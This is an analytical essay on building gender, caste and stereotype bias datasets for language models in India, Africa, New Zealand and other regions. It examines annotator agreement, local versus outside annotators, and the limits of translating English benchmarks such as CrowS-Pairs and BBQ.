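Agreement among the women was only 0.08. When Hada and colleagues removed answers that had taken less than 30 seconds, agreement rose only to 0.11, so haste was not the main problem. In 30% of answers, the women had chosen the same sentence as both most and least biased. Random choices would have produced this about 25% of the time, because there were four sentences to choose from. Some of the women may have thought the two questions meant the same thing.

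Hada and colleagues do not name their measure of agreement, so 0.08 is hard to interpret exactly, but the labels were of little use on either of two readings. If the measure works like kappa, the women agreed slightly more often than they would have by chance. If it is the share of sets for which two women gave the same pair of answers, chance alone would produce about the same figure. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose a most and a different least biased sentence, so two people guessing would match 1/12 of the time, or about 0.083.

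The number of sets that more than one woman labelled is also unclear. With two sets for every sentence, there should have been about 4,000. Fifteen women labelling 261 each could give at most 3,915 answers, fewer than one per set. The agreement figure therefore depends only on the sets that more than one woman labelled, which may have been a small part of the total.

In interviews afterwards, most of the women said they had not understood the training. Some had trouble with the video call, and others found the explanation confusing. They also struggled with the formal Hindi of the sentences or thought the sentences made no sense. Low pay is an unlikely explanation, since Hada and colleagues say Karya pays 20 times the minimum wage.

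### Sentences from somewhere else

Native Hindi speakers then reviewed the sentences and found that about 30% did not fit life in rural India:

| Problem | Share of sentences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No clear meaning in translation | 11% | "The country discovered new land" |
| Words that are uncommon in India | 17% | "dating", "cowboy" |
| Unfamiliar scenes or expressions | 2% | "Thanksgiving", "bachelorette", "mowing the lawn" |

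Comparing sentences in sets makes this problem worse. If 30% of the sentences were unsuitable and the sets were roughly random, the chance that all four sentences in a set were suitable was 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so about three quarters of the sets would have contained at least one unsuitable sentence. A woman who didn't know what a cowboy was could still have judged the other three sentences, but she couldn't have said with confidence whether the one about the cowboy was the most biased.

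The six Indian researchers who had checked similar sentences in English rejected only 8%, though the figures are not directly comparable because they read different sentences and were thinking about India as a whole. Still, someone who had been to university and spoke fluent English might easily have accepted "dating", since being Indian was not enough to predict what women in Kannauj would understand.

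We can't tell how much of the confusion came from the sentences, because the women also faced an unfamiliar task, formal language and poor training. The study had no comparison group of women given better sentences or simpler questions. A useful next step would have been to give the same women sentences from the Lucknow workshop and ask, yes or no, whether each was unfair to women. If they had agreed more often, the original materials would have been the problem; if not, the women might have had different views about gender bias.

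Hada and colleagues recommend more intensive training with a test beforehand, sentences that suit the community, and a simpler task. They also suggest using games to collect sentences, since the frog exercise had worked well. These changes are sensible, but the app could also have prevented the most obvious error by not accepting the same sentence twice. Even a short practice round would probably have revealed that nearly a third of the answers were contradictory.

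### Urban graduates and rural women

Hada and colleagues contrast the women in Kannauj with "urban audiences", who they say can complete such tasks accurately. Their evidence is the 2023 study, which used Best-Worst Scaling successfully with staff at Microsoft's research laboratory in India. But the two groups differed in much more than where they lived:

| | 2023 study | Kannauj trial |
|---|---|---|
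| Annotators | 20 graduates at Microsoft Research India | 15 low-income rural women |
| Men and women | 12 men, 8 women | 15 women |
| Language of the sentences | English | Hindi, translated from English |
| Number of sentences | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Judgements per sentence | 16 to 24 | about 8 |
| Reported consistency | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The two consistency figures also measure different things. *Fifty Shades of Bias* randomly split the answers to each set into two halves, scored the sentences separately from each half and calculated the correlation between the scores. The average correlation over 100 repetitions was 0.86. The Kannauj figure compares individual answers, which are less reliable than averages.

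The formula for the reliability of an average gives a rough idea of the difference. If a single judgement had a reliability of only 0.11, the average of ten would have

(10 × 0.11) / (1 + 9 × 0.11) ≈ 0.55

Some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.08 comes from how the researchers measured consistency. The contradictory answers and the interviews are better evidence that the rural women struggled.

Annotators counted as local in other Indian projects tend to be more like the Microsoft staff than like the women in Kannauj. *IndiBias* (2024), a test of language models for stereotypes common in India, employed two doctoral students in computer science and three graduates in computer applications. The *GENDIS* annotators had degrees in fields such as engineering and law. A dataset annotated entirely by Indians can therefore still reflect only the views of people who went to university.

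Education may affect labels even when everyone understands the task. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites earlier work in which researchers trained models on the same text labelled by different groups of annotators. The models' performance differed significantly according to the annotators' education, age and first language. The Kannauj trial can't show whether rural women judge sexism differently from graduates, because the women's answers mostly reflected confusion about the task.

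To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same Hindi sentences, in language both understand, and train them equally well. They would also need to vary sex and caste separately from rural life. Otherwise, if the Kannauj women objected to a sentence that the Microsoft staff accepted, nobody could tell whether this was because they lived in a village, left school early, belonged to a marginalised caste or were women.

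### Would outsiders have done worse?

The Hindi study had no annotators from the Global North, so it does not measure their errors. A Hindi speaker in Toronto would probably have recognised "Thanksgiving" and "cowboy", and might have agreed with other emigrants much more often than the women in Kannauj agreed with one another. If the team had chosen annotators by their agreement scores, it might have hired the emigrants, even though those scores would partly have reflected the sentences' North American content.

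Other research gives some reason to expect outsiders to make mistakes. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Hall and colleagues that people living outside a region are more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotypical depictions of it as representative. This is closer to the comparison needed to support the warning, but the finding is about judging whether a depiction is representative, not whether a Hindi sentence is biased.

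The Kannauj trial suggests that Northern influence can enter a dataset through its source material as well as its annotators. An American company's model had generated the sentences in English, and the guidelines came from a task that graduates had done in English. Replacing the annotators with local women did not make the dataset local, and the imported material made it hard for them to use their knowledge of Hindi and village life. But most of the people who chose this material were researchers working in India, so moving the whole project there would not have solved the problem either.

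### Karya's later projects

Karya has since run projects that let annotators write more of the material themselves. Between June and August 2025, it worked with Microsoft Research India and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to test health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Hamna and colleagues first interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations about the questions people ask and how to judge the answers. Fifteen paid workers then drew on their own experience to write questions and rate the chatbots' replies.

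This avoids asking people about cowboys, but the workers were very different from those in Kannauj. Fourteen of the 15 had undergraduate or graduate education, and all used chatbots regularly. The project therefore can't show whether a better-designed task would have helped women who left school early.

Sanmati, a much larger project on gender bias, comes closer. *Sanmati* (Husain, Seshadri and Tadakaluri, 2026) describes how Karya recruited 20,000 women in eight Indian states to work in six languages. Safiya Husain and Vivek Seshadri had worked on the Hindi study. The account appears in *Real-World Impact of AI and Gender Empowerment* (2026), a casebook that the Indian government and UN Women launched together.

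The women in Sanmati wrote and evaluated sentences about everyday gender bias instead of only ranking translated ones. In each language, 10 to 15 of them attended workshops to discuss how bias appears in their communities. They helped shape the labelling categories, which cover whether a sentence is biased, in which direction and how openly. Training was still remote, but Karya recruited many participants through women's self-help groups, which helped them learn together.

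Husain and colleagues report more than 15,000 curated sentences. They acknowledge that some collected sentences were unsuitable, and that annotators agreed well enough only after repeated changes to the categories. They give no agreement figures, so it is impossible to say how much the new design improved on 0.08. It is also not entirely clear who assigned the final labels. Husain and colleagues say only that the sentences were manually coded, while the government's summary, IndiaAI's *Sanmati*, credits the women who attended the workshops.

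If those women did most of the labelling, Sanmati would show that a small group of trained local annotators can work with material from a much larger group. This would cost less than teaching 20,000 people a complicated set of categories, but the choice of annotators would be important. The account does not describe the women's schooling or how they compared with the other participants.

The project also excluded some of the poorest women, because participants needed their own Android phone and an internet connection. Some participants faced tension at home when male relatives were unfamiliar with phone-based work. Each woman received 2,000 rupees for four or five hours, so paying all 20,000 would have cost about 40 million rupees. At the exchange rate *GENDIS* used for its Indian annotators, this is roughly $440,000, or $29 for each curated sentence.

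## Bias datasets built in the places they describe

The women in Kannauj had to judge sentences that an American company's model had written in English. Other teams have asked local people to supply the material as well as judge it. Their reports are the main evidence for the fifth premise, that local construction is feasible and does better than the alternatives. They give much stronger evidence that it is feasible than that it does better.

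Few of these projects left everything to local people. For the African hate speech collection, native speakers suggested search words and labelled the tweets, but Muhammad and colleagues used the same categories in all 15 languages. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked Indian students to write down stereotypes they knew. *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) asked people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa a similar question by telephone. *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) had speakers of 16 languages write stereotypes and check one another's. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to suggest stereotypes in 20 languages, then asked residents which ones existed.

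| Dataset | Who supplied the material | Who set the categories | Who labelled it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African tweets | Twitter users, found mostly through native speakers' keywords | Research team | 3 to 11 native speakers per language | About 90,000 tweets |
| Indian survey | 655 students | Research team, afterwards | Nobody; the team counted how many students named each stereotype | Over 2,000 stereotypes |
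| African phone interviews | 410 residents | Research team and two local organisations | The same residents | 3,534 stereotypes |
| Stereotypes in 16 languages | 43 speakers | The speakers, by discussion | The speakers | 304 stereotypes |
| Stereotypes in 20 languages | Google's PaLM 2 model | Research team | Three residents per stereotype | 25,861 stereotypes |

The 43 speakers who did all the work themselves produced the smallest dataset. PaLM 2 produced 85 times as many stereotypes as they did, and local people only checked its output.

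### Asking people instead of giving them a list

Annotators who check a list of stereotypes can reject wrong ones but cannot add missing ones, so Dev and colleagues asked an open question instead. They hired a coordinator in each of four parts of India to reach students at an urban and a suburban university. Each student wrote down between 5 and 15 stereotypes, including the group each was about and what people say about that group.

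Two earlier collections covered only 27 Indian identities between them, and the students named about 500 more. Two students at the suburban university in the south wrote that the Mangala, a southern caste, are barbers, and no student elsewhere did. All 24 students who described Gujaratis as businesspeople were in western India. Dev and colleagues point out that the students who called north-eastern Indians "Chinese" all came from other regions. But the survey included no universities in the north-east, so this doesn't show that people there are unaware of the stereotype.

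Each student received 1,000 rupees. At the exchange rate in the Hindi study, the 655 usable surveys cost about $7,900, or less than $4 per stereotype, compared with roughly $29 per curated sentence in Karya's Sanmati project. Neither figure includes staff time. The students were much easier to recruit and instruct than low-income women in eight states, which probably explains much of the difference.

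Many people in sub-Saharan Africa speak languages that they seldom write, so Verma and colleagues worked with two organisations in the region, Mantaray and RAIN Africa, to interview people by phone in the language they preferred. They held 410 interviews, each lasting no more than 15 minutes. The Swahili answers mention 168 groups that are missing from the Swahili part of Bhutani and colleagues' dataset, and only four that appear in it. One reason is that Bhutani and colleagues included only nationalities and regions, while the interviewees could name any group. Ghanaians supplied three quarters of the stereotypes about professions, including that police officers are corrupt and that nurses are disrespectful.

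Writing the answers down was harder because many interviewers spoke a language fluently but could not write it well, and standard keyboards lack some of the letters. They wrote all but the Swahili answers in English, and professional linguists later translated these back into the original languages. The Twi text in the dataset is therefore a translation of an English version of what people said in Twi.

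The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English. Suppose a man in Kumasi uses a harsh Twi word for "lazy" and rates the stereotype 5 out of 5 for offensiveness. The interviewer writes "lazy" in English, and the linguist chooses an ordinary Twi word for it. The dataset would pair the top rating with a fairly mild sentence. Verma and colleagues accept that their method may lose such nuances, but say they chose it to cover more languages.

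### Categories that fit some languages better than others

Muhammad and colleagues' annotators chose from the same six targets in every language. In eight of the 15 languages, they never used "disability". In Tigrinya, they marked politics 2,251 times and all the other targets combined fewer than 700 times. A list limited to race, religion and gender would not have covered most of that hatred.

Politics also accounted for 1,096 of the 1,230 targets in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. This may partly reflect how the team found the tweets, because native speakers searched the accounts of public figures known for hateful or abusive posts. But the team used the same method for Twi, where annotators marked ethnicity 245 times and politics only 32 times, so the method alone can't explain the difference.

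Mitchell and colleagues gave the speakers more control over the categories. The speakers began with a list of identities and wrote as many stereotypes as they could, deciding through discussion what counted as a stereotype. The categories they agreed on include body weight, field of study and whether someone lives in a city. They then translated each stereotype into English and from there into the other languages, and marked the places where they recognised it. A Hindi speaker contributed the idea that children are pure at heart, which was familiar in more than 30 regions.

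Other researchers may not be able to use everything that local people write. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) describes a test that replaces one social group with another in a sentence. The test requires sentences that name the group before the attribute, with wording that doesn't depend on the group. "Working women can't be good mothers" doesn't qualify, because changing "women" to "men" would also require changing "mothers". Of Mitchell and colleagues' 304 stereotypes, 194 fit the test in English and only 158 in Chinese.

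### Two countries that share a language

Bhutani and colleagues collected separate judgements from countries that share a language. They gave PaLM 2 a few known stereotypes and had it complete pairs of a group and an attribute. Three residents of each country then said whether each pair was a stereotype there. The table shows the results for pairs that people in both countries judged. The last row is a version of kappa for three annotators, calculated from the percentages above it.

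| | Spain | Mexico | Portugal | Brazil | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Spanish | Spanish | Portuguese | Portuguese | Bengali | Bengali |
| Pairs judged | 1,229 | 1,229 | 1,138 | 1,138 | 650 | 650 |
| Recognised by at least one annotator | 65.8% | 89.6% | 79.7% | 98.0% | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Recognised by at least two | 31.0% | 35.2% | 45.4% | 74.5% | 35.6% | 87.5% |
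| Recognised by all three | 11.6% | 9.6% | 21.9% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| Kappa | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.23 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Annotators in Bangladesh confirmed more than twice as many Bengali stereotypes as those in India. Bhutani and colleagues conclude that views of stereotypes differ between countries even when the language is the same. At first sight, the result is strong evidence for that conclusion.

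The kappa scores make this conclusion less certain. In Brazil, all three annotators gave the same answer for 29.7% of the pairs (27.7% where all said yes and 2.0% where none did). For the other 70.3%, two annotators agreed and the third did not, so only one of the three possible pairings matched. On average, then, two Brazilians agreed on

0.297 + 0.703 × ⅓ ≈ 0.531

of the pairs. They answered "stereotype" about 66.7% of the time, so by chance alone they would have agreed on

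0.667² + 0.333² ≈ 0.556

of them. The Brazilians agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. So did the Mexicans, and agreement in Bangladesh was barely above chance. These annotators said yes more often than those in the other country, but they hardly agreed on which stereotypes exist.

Selection might explain part of this. If at least one Brazilian had already recognised most of the shared pairs, the list would leave out pairs that all the Brazilians rejected, and kappa would be too low. The 98.0% in the table is consistent with this, but it could equally come from annotators who were quick to say yes.

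A few striking examples from a list of 1,229 pairs are weak evidence too. All three Mexicans but none of the Spaniards recognised the stereotype that Guatemalans are indigenous, which makes sense because Guatemala borders Mexico. But if the two panels' answers had been unrelated, about 40 pairs would still have split this way (0.342 × 0.096 × 1,229 ≈ 40). A second panel in each country would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much two panels from the same country differ.

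### Three annotators in New Zealand

Local annotators can also disagree in a rich country where nearly everyone speaks the same language. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (2023), Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues wanted to measure how language models portray Māori, Pacific and white New Zealanders. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, openings such as "The brown Māori person worked as" and collected 285 completed texts. Three men familiar with New Zealand society, one of them Māori, labelled each portrayal as positive, negative, neutral or unclear.

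All three annotators agreed on 96 texts, or about 34%. Most agreement figures compare two annotators at a time. By that measure, the average pair agreed on between 34% and 56% of the texts, depending on how often two of the three matched on the rest. Even 56% is poor for three people with similar backgrounds. All were between 20 and 40, had at least a master's degree and knew about language models.

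The annotators disagreed partly about what the labels meant. For example, labelling a text negative because it says that a Māori man works as a janitor treats janitors as inferior, but not labelling it negative might overlook a model that keeps giving Māori low-paid jobs. The annotators also thought that "Māori can read and write" sounds positive but has troubling implications. They found crime easier to judge, and 25 of the 41 texts that all three called negative mentioned it.

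The guidelines consisted mainly of a short definition and two example sentences from an earlier study. As in the British experiment with short and detailed instructions, the brief definition left most decisions to the annotators. Yogarajan and colleagues recommend clearer instructions and group discussions of disputed labels. They also suggest dividing annotators into at least two groups, each with a member of the minority concerned.

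A majority vote would have let the two non-Māori annotators overrule the Māori one on every text about Māori. Hiring local people at random would not prevent this. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, so a random panel of three would have no Māori members 57% of the time (0.83³ ≈ 0.57) and a Māori majority only about 8% of the time.

### Students, researchers and people without phones

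Most of these annotators and contributors were unusually well educated. Dev and colleagues surveyed only university students, 92.5% of them aged 18 to 24, who wrote in English. Bhutani and colleagues required annotators to read and write English as well as the language they were judging. People who could not write English, such as older Kenyans who speak only Swahili, could not have contributed to either dataset.

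Dev and colleagues deliberately chose government-run and government-aided universities, which reserve places for disadvantaged castes. Even so, only 6% of the students said they belonged to the Scheduled Castes, an official category for Dalits, whom other castes have traditionally treated as untouchable. About 17% of India's population belonged to this category in the 2011 census. The General category, which covers people outside the groups with reserved places, made up 55% of the students.

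Verma and colleagues came closer to a cross-section of society. They set quotas for the main ethnic groups and interviewed people from 56 groups, aged from 18 to over 65. Interviewing by phone also let people take part without writing. But the team may have missed people in remote areas with no phone or a poor connection, and it suggests visiting them in person.

Reaj and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in Bangladesh, where research on Bengali still underrepresents rural people. They report that poor digital access, formal instructions and a complicated task made annotation difficult for rural and low-income participants, and that about 30% of the data did not suit the culture. The Hindi study has the same findings, including the 30% figure, and the paper repeats other figures from that study, so it adds little independent evidence about annotation problems in villages. Its acknowledgement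 of the gap is still useful, because it shows that a team based partly in Dhaka does not automatically reach rural people.

Some contributors did not live in the communities they described. Many of Mitchell and colleagues' 43 speakers worked at universities and companies in Europe and North America, and could write about places where they had once lived. Of the 37 regions they covered, 19 are Arab countries, and the only one in Spanish-speaking Latin America is the Dominican Republic. A few Arabic speakers are unlikely to know everyday prejudice in both Mauritania and Oman. However, a strict rule against annotators in the Global North would have kept many of the speakers from working on their own languages. No residents repeated the task, so the project can't show what the emigrants missed.

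### When the majority shares the prejudice

Representative local annotators may share the prejudice they are supposed to identify, which is a more serious problem that better recruitment would not remove. An upper-caste annotator in Delhi may see an insult to Dalits as a plain fact, and a panel in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality may vote that an attack on gay people is harmless. Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, count both Māori and low-caste Indians as under-represented societies, although both live alongside groups with much better access to data and technology. Moving annotation from California to Delhi or Auckland therefore does not by itself give low-caste Indians or Māori a say in it.

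Dev and colleagues' survey shows how unequal local stereotypes can be. They scored some of the attributes using offensiveness ratings from the original SeeGULL project, on a scale from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive):

| Group | Average offensiveness of its stereotypes |
|---|---|
| Muslims | 2.71 |
| Dalits and Scheduled Castes | 2.33 |
| Sikhs | 0.67 |
| Christians | 0.33 |
| Hindus | −0.50 |
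| Brahmins | −0.74 |

These averages cover only the 217 of about 1,400 attributes that appear in the older list. That list has no ratings for some of the worst insults, such as a derogatory regional word for dark skin.

The survey asked which stereotypes the students knew, not which they believed, so the table does not prove that they were prejudiced. For a project that collects stereotypes, this is the best answer to the objection. A bigot and a victim can both report that people call Dalits untouchable, and some of the students who reported this belonged to the Scheduled Castes. Dev and colleagues also publish how many people of each caste, religion and gender named each stereotype, so other researchers can examine each group's answers separately.

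The same answer doesn't work for hate speech labels, which require a judgement about whether a post is acceptable. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that no group of annotators can represent every view of hatred. Even the individual votes they published cannot show an objection that no annotator would have made. Their list of targets also omits sexual orientation, so annotators would have had to mark an attack on gay people as "gender" or "other".

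Recruiting local members of the targeted group and reporting their votes separately makes more sense than using annotators from the Global North, who may also be prejudiced and are less likely to recognise a casteist insult in Hindi. Dataset builders would then have to decide whose view prevails when a Dalit annotator disagrees with two upper-caste annotators, and none of these projects offers a general rule for this.

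### How far to trust three people

Most of the projects relied on very few people for each label. In seven of the 15 African languages, three people labelled the entire dataset, so one person's habits could affect thousands of tweets. The way a team selects text can raise agreement between annotators, which weakens the usual defence that the annotators agreed. In eight languages, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, as they had for Hausa. Kappa averaged 0.73 in those languages and 0.58 in the other seven. Muhammad and colleagues attribute some of their highest scores to choosing such tweets in advance.

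Bhutani and colleagues included a stereotype in their dataset if at least one of three annotators recognised it. Under this rule, a stereotype known to only one person in ten would still be included 27% of the time if the annotators were chosen at random (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). They publish the number of votes, so users can apply a stricter rule. Dev and colleagues' counts, which draw on hundreds of people, are a better guide to how common a stereotype is, although they may leave out students who knew a stereotype but didn't think of it.

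### Distress and danger

Hate speech can be more upsetting to read for the people it targets, and annotators recruited locally are more likely to belong to those groups. Muhammad and colleagues paid more than the minimum wage and allowed annotators to stop at any time. These are sensible minimum protections, but people who need the money may find it hard to stop. The team does not report how many did, or whether the work affected anyone's health.

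Training annotators can add to their distress. Yogarajan and colleagues thought some annotators might need to learn about stereotypes before they could recognise them, but were reluctant to show people harmful material. They also decided not to release their full dataset because the annotators had disagreed so much. Mitchell and colleagues' dataset is available only on request, according to FBK Magazine, which is published by an Italian research institute that took part in the project.

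Crediting annotators also conflicts with protecting them. Mitchell and colleagues made every annotator an author, which gave the speakers recognition that crowdworkers almost never receive. Verma and colleagues removed identifying details so that nobody can trace a stereotype about the Kikuyu to the person who reported it. Anonymity is probably the better choice when neighbours or the authorities might punish someone for an answer. Being named is usually less risky for researchers at well-known institutions than for a shopkeeper in a divided town.

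### Better than what?

The projects show that local people can build bias datasets in dozens of languages, at least with outside support. Google researchers led or co-led three of the five projects, and the African hate speech collection received money from the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charity. It is less clear whether local teams could afford this work without Northern money, or how much freedom they have when they accept it.

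The reports contain much less evidence that local datasets are more accurate. Builders usually started work because their language had no suitable dataset, and hiring outside annotators for comparison would have used up money they needed for local ones. Instead, they tend to report how much new material they found, but new material is not necessarily better. For example, only about 5% of the stereotypes Bhutani and colleagues collected also appear in the English SeeGULL, partly because the team chose to add stereotypes about regions within countries, which make up more than half of the new collection. Among stereotypes about nationalities, the overlap is about 10%.

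Dev and colleagues came closest to measuring an improvement. They tested whether four language models would wrongly classify sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" as implying sentences such as "The alcoholic person bought a cake". The models made this error in 6.2% to 9.1% of cases with older lists of Indian regional stereotypes, and in 10.7% to 16.0% after the team added the students' stereotypes. The older lists had therefore missed associations that the models had learned.

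The team used only stereotypes from the 500 most frequently named, which the models were more likely to have learned. More importantly, people in India had already checked the older lists, so the comparison doesn't show that local people do better than outsiders. It does suggest that local people contribute more when they can write their own examples than when they can only approve someone else's.

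A fairly cheap test could address that. Researchers could ask Indians who have lived abroad for ten years the same open question, then have a separate panel in India judge both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. If the emigrants produced nearly all the common stereotypes and few outdated ones, dataset builders would have little reason to exclude them. If they missed many that are common in India now, builders would have a figure for what local knowledge adds.

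## Translated datasets and language models as substitutes for local annotators

Local teams have built bias datasets in dozens of languages, but people speak thousands. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) argue in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* that researchers can never cover all the world's languages and cultures this way. If they are right, many communities will have to rely on cheaper substitutes, such as translated English tests, questions generated from Wikipedia or labels from a language model.

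### Can datasets cover every culture?

Ramesh and colleagues describe problems beyond the number of languages. Each language has dialects, many people mix languages, and usage keeps changing. India and Nepal both have caste hierarchies, but the castes and their names differ. A single dataset per language would therefore miss a lot of prejudice and gradually go out of date. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that researchers must move beyond datasets that each measure a few types of bias.

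Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with a view they attribute to *You Reap What You Sow* (Talat, Névéol and colleagues, 2022), that developers should build systems for use only in specific cultural contexts. They consider that approach impractical, partly because so many people who don't speak English already use language technology, and partly because many countries have mixed populations.

Talat and colleagues probably do not hold this view. They write that language models "should only be used for languages that they have been developed for", but they are criticising the dominance of English in that passage, and the sentence seems to describe an assumption behind that dominance, not a recommendation. They clearly want more datasets from different cultures, "ideally covering all languages", with help from people who have experienced harmful language.

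Ramesh and colleagues also call for better tests that cover more cultures, so the two papers agree more than they first appear to. Neither offers a way to measure bias without datasets, and any such method would still need someone who can tell whether a sentence is prejudiced in a particular place.

Being unable to cover everything is also a poor reason not to cover the largest languages. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024 and found no bias tests for five of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, including Hausa and Javanese. Dev and colleagues paid Indian students a total of about $7,900 for their survey of stereotypes. Even at ten times that price, similar surveys for all 35 languages would together cost less than $3 million, not counting staff time.

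The objection is much stronger for small languages, where there may never be enough money or researchers for a local project. But translation is also least dependable for these languages because, as Talat and colleagues point out, machine translation works much better for languages with plenty of data.

### One sentence in translation

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested what happens to English bias items after machine translation. In one item, a language model reads "The nurse completed the overnight shift at the hospital." There are two possible continuations: "She was exhausted from caring for patients all night", and the same sentence with "He". The score compares how likely the model finds each one:

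score = P(she) / (P(she) + P(he))

Here P is the model's average probability per token (a word or part of a word). If P is 0.30 for the "she" sentence and 0.20 for the "he" sentence, the score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, which indicates a preference for the stereotype. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

In Swahili, *alikuwa* means both "he was" and "she was", so an item's two continuations can become identical in translation. The score is then P / (P + P) = 0.5 whatever the model associates with nurses, which makes the broken item look perfectly fair. Kumar found and removed 37 such items, including 14 in Swahili and 13 in Spanish, from 2,534 translations into seven languages.

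A Spanish translation could keep the contrast with the pronouns *ella* and *él*, but a nurse is either *enfermera* (female) or *enfermero* (male), so the first sentence would already reveal the nurse's sex. A model that prefers the matching pronoun may simply be following Spanish grammar. Other teams have replaced pronouns with names or with "the man" and "the woman", but this can make sentences less natural.

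Most translation problems are harder to spot. Kumar had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, judge the remaining 2,497 translations. It rated 69% as fully preserving the contrast between the two continuations, 30% as partly preserving it and under 1% as losing it. In Korean, only 55% were rated as fully preserving it, mostly because the continuations used different levels of politeness. Elsewhere, the name "Ebony" had been translated as a type of wood. Native speakers might have found more errors.

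Kumar then tested ten small, older open models. Their average score was 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that they are less biased in Hindi. To check, Kumar measured how well a model's score on one version of an item predicted its score on another.

| Versions compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| English and reworded English | 0.48 |
| English and any translation | 0.23 |
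| English and a fully preserved translation | 0.27 |
| Hindi translation and reworded Hindi | 0.84 |
| Spanish translation and reworded Spanish | 0.82 |

The Hindi and Spanish rewordings changed less text than most of the English ones, so the last two figures look somewhat better than they should. Still, the models responded consistently to the Hindi items, though differently than to the English originals. Either the models have different associations in Hindi, or translation changed what the sentences express. The experiment can't distinguish the two, but in either case a lower Hindi average is not evidence of less bias. It also doesn't show whether a model repeats the prejudices that matter most in India.

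Researchers still use machine translation in place of local annotators. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4 on English bias questions that a commercial program had translated into five languages.

### Adapting an English test by hand

Human translators can repair or drop sentences that make no sense in another country. *French CrowS-Pairs* (Névéol, Dupont and colleagues, 2022) adapted CrowS-Pairs, an American set of 1,508 sentence pairs. Each pair contrasts a stereotype about a disadvantaged group with the same sentence about an advantaged one. The translators were all native French speakers, and a second person checked each translation.

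| What the translators did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Dropped as specific to American culture | 24 |
| Dropped as untranslatable | 17 |
| Changed a person's name | 361 |
| Changed an origin, country or place | 119 |
| Changed a religion, sport, food or other detail | 40 |
| Corrected a fault in the English pair | 150 |

They kept 1,467 pairs, or 97%. They altered at most 46% of these, because a pair may have had more than one type of change. One dropped sentence describes a man whose horse rears at the sight of the Ku Klux Klan. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) left out 45 pairs, many of them the same ones.

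The 97% figure overstates how well translation worked. "Mexicans love to cook tacos" became a French sentence about Moroccans and couscous, which suits France much better. But because the two sentences test attitudes to different groups, a difference between their scores no longer isolates the effect of language. A literal translation would keep the comparison but test French models on a group that matters less in France.

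Some of the sentences that remained may not express a stereotype in France. Volunteers sorted translated sentences by type of bias, and in 18% of roughly 2,600 answers they said the sentence fitted none of the categories. But some of the originals were also unclear, and no Americans did the same task for comparison. According to Kumar, later work by Karën Fort and colleagues also shows that translated items still reflect the source culture.

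Névéol and colleagues also asked the public for French stereotypes. In two months, 26 volunteers submitted 229, and the team turned them into 210 new pairs in about ten hours. Many were about people from particular French regions, which no translation of an American test would have included. The process took far less work than translating 1,500 pairs, but it depended on volunteers the team reached mainly through French research networks.

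### Sorting items before translating them

KoBBQ, a Korean test published in 2024, introduced a more systematic procedure for adapting BBQ, an American set of multiple-choice questions. A BBQ item might describe a grandfather and grandson outside a Walmart and ask which of them was struggling with a phone app. The passage doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that chooses the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

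The Korean team sorted BBQ's templates into those that would work in Korea after translation, those that needed a different target group, and those to remove. It then wrote new templates about Korean stereotypes and used a survey to verify the target groups. The team also replaced details that were too American, such as changing rugby to basketball. The Korean dataset has 76,028 examples in 12 categories, according to *PBBQ* (2025), which presents a Persian test. The Filipino version in *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) follows the same procedure.

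Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaBBQ*, applied it to Bangladesh and give a full count:

| Category | Translated directly | American details or groups changed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Socio-economic status | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Physical appearance | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Age | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Gender identity | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Religion | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Race, nationality and sexual orientation | 0 | 0 | 168 |
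| Total | 76 | 64 | 203 |

In the second column, Walmart became Shwapno, a Bangladeshi supermarket chain, and cocaine became yaba, another illegal drug. The team removed a template that linked beards with poverty, because a beard can be a sign of religious faith in Bangladesh. Most of the religion templates concerned groups that are rare there, such as Mormons, or reflected Western ideas about Muslims.

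Gomes and colleagues removed 59% of the templates, compared with 3% of the pairs in French, but these figures don't show how much each country differs from America, because the tests and the rules for keeping items were different. The French translators often replaced an American minority with a French one, whereas Gomes's team removed whole categories. They left out sexual orientation because they thought the templates needed separate checks led by the community concerned, not because Bangladesh has no such prejudice.

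They also wrote 466 new templates about subjects such as divorced women, madrasa graduates and people from particular districts. They used language models to help draft these and took most of the stereotypes from local newspapers and research. Even so, 94 failed when three Bangladeshi students checked whether each template pointed to the intended group and described a common attitude. Nobody checked the 140 adapted American templates in this way, and some would probably fail.

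The local templates also revealed more bias. BBQ's score for questions without enough information is

(share of answers other than the correct "unknown") × (2 × share of the named people who fit the stereotype − 1)

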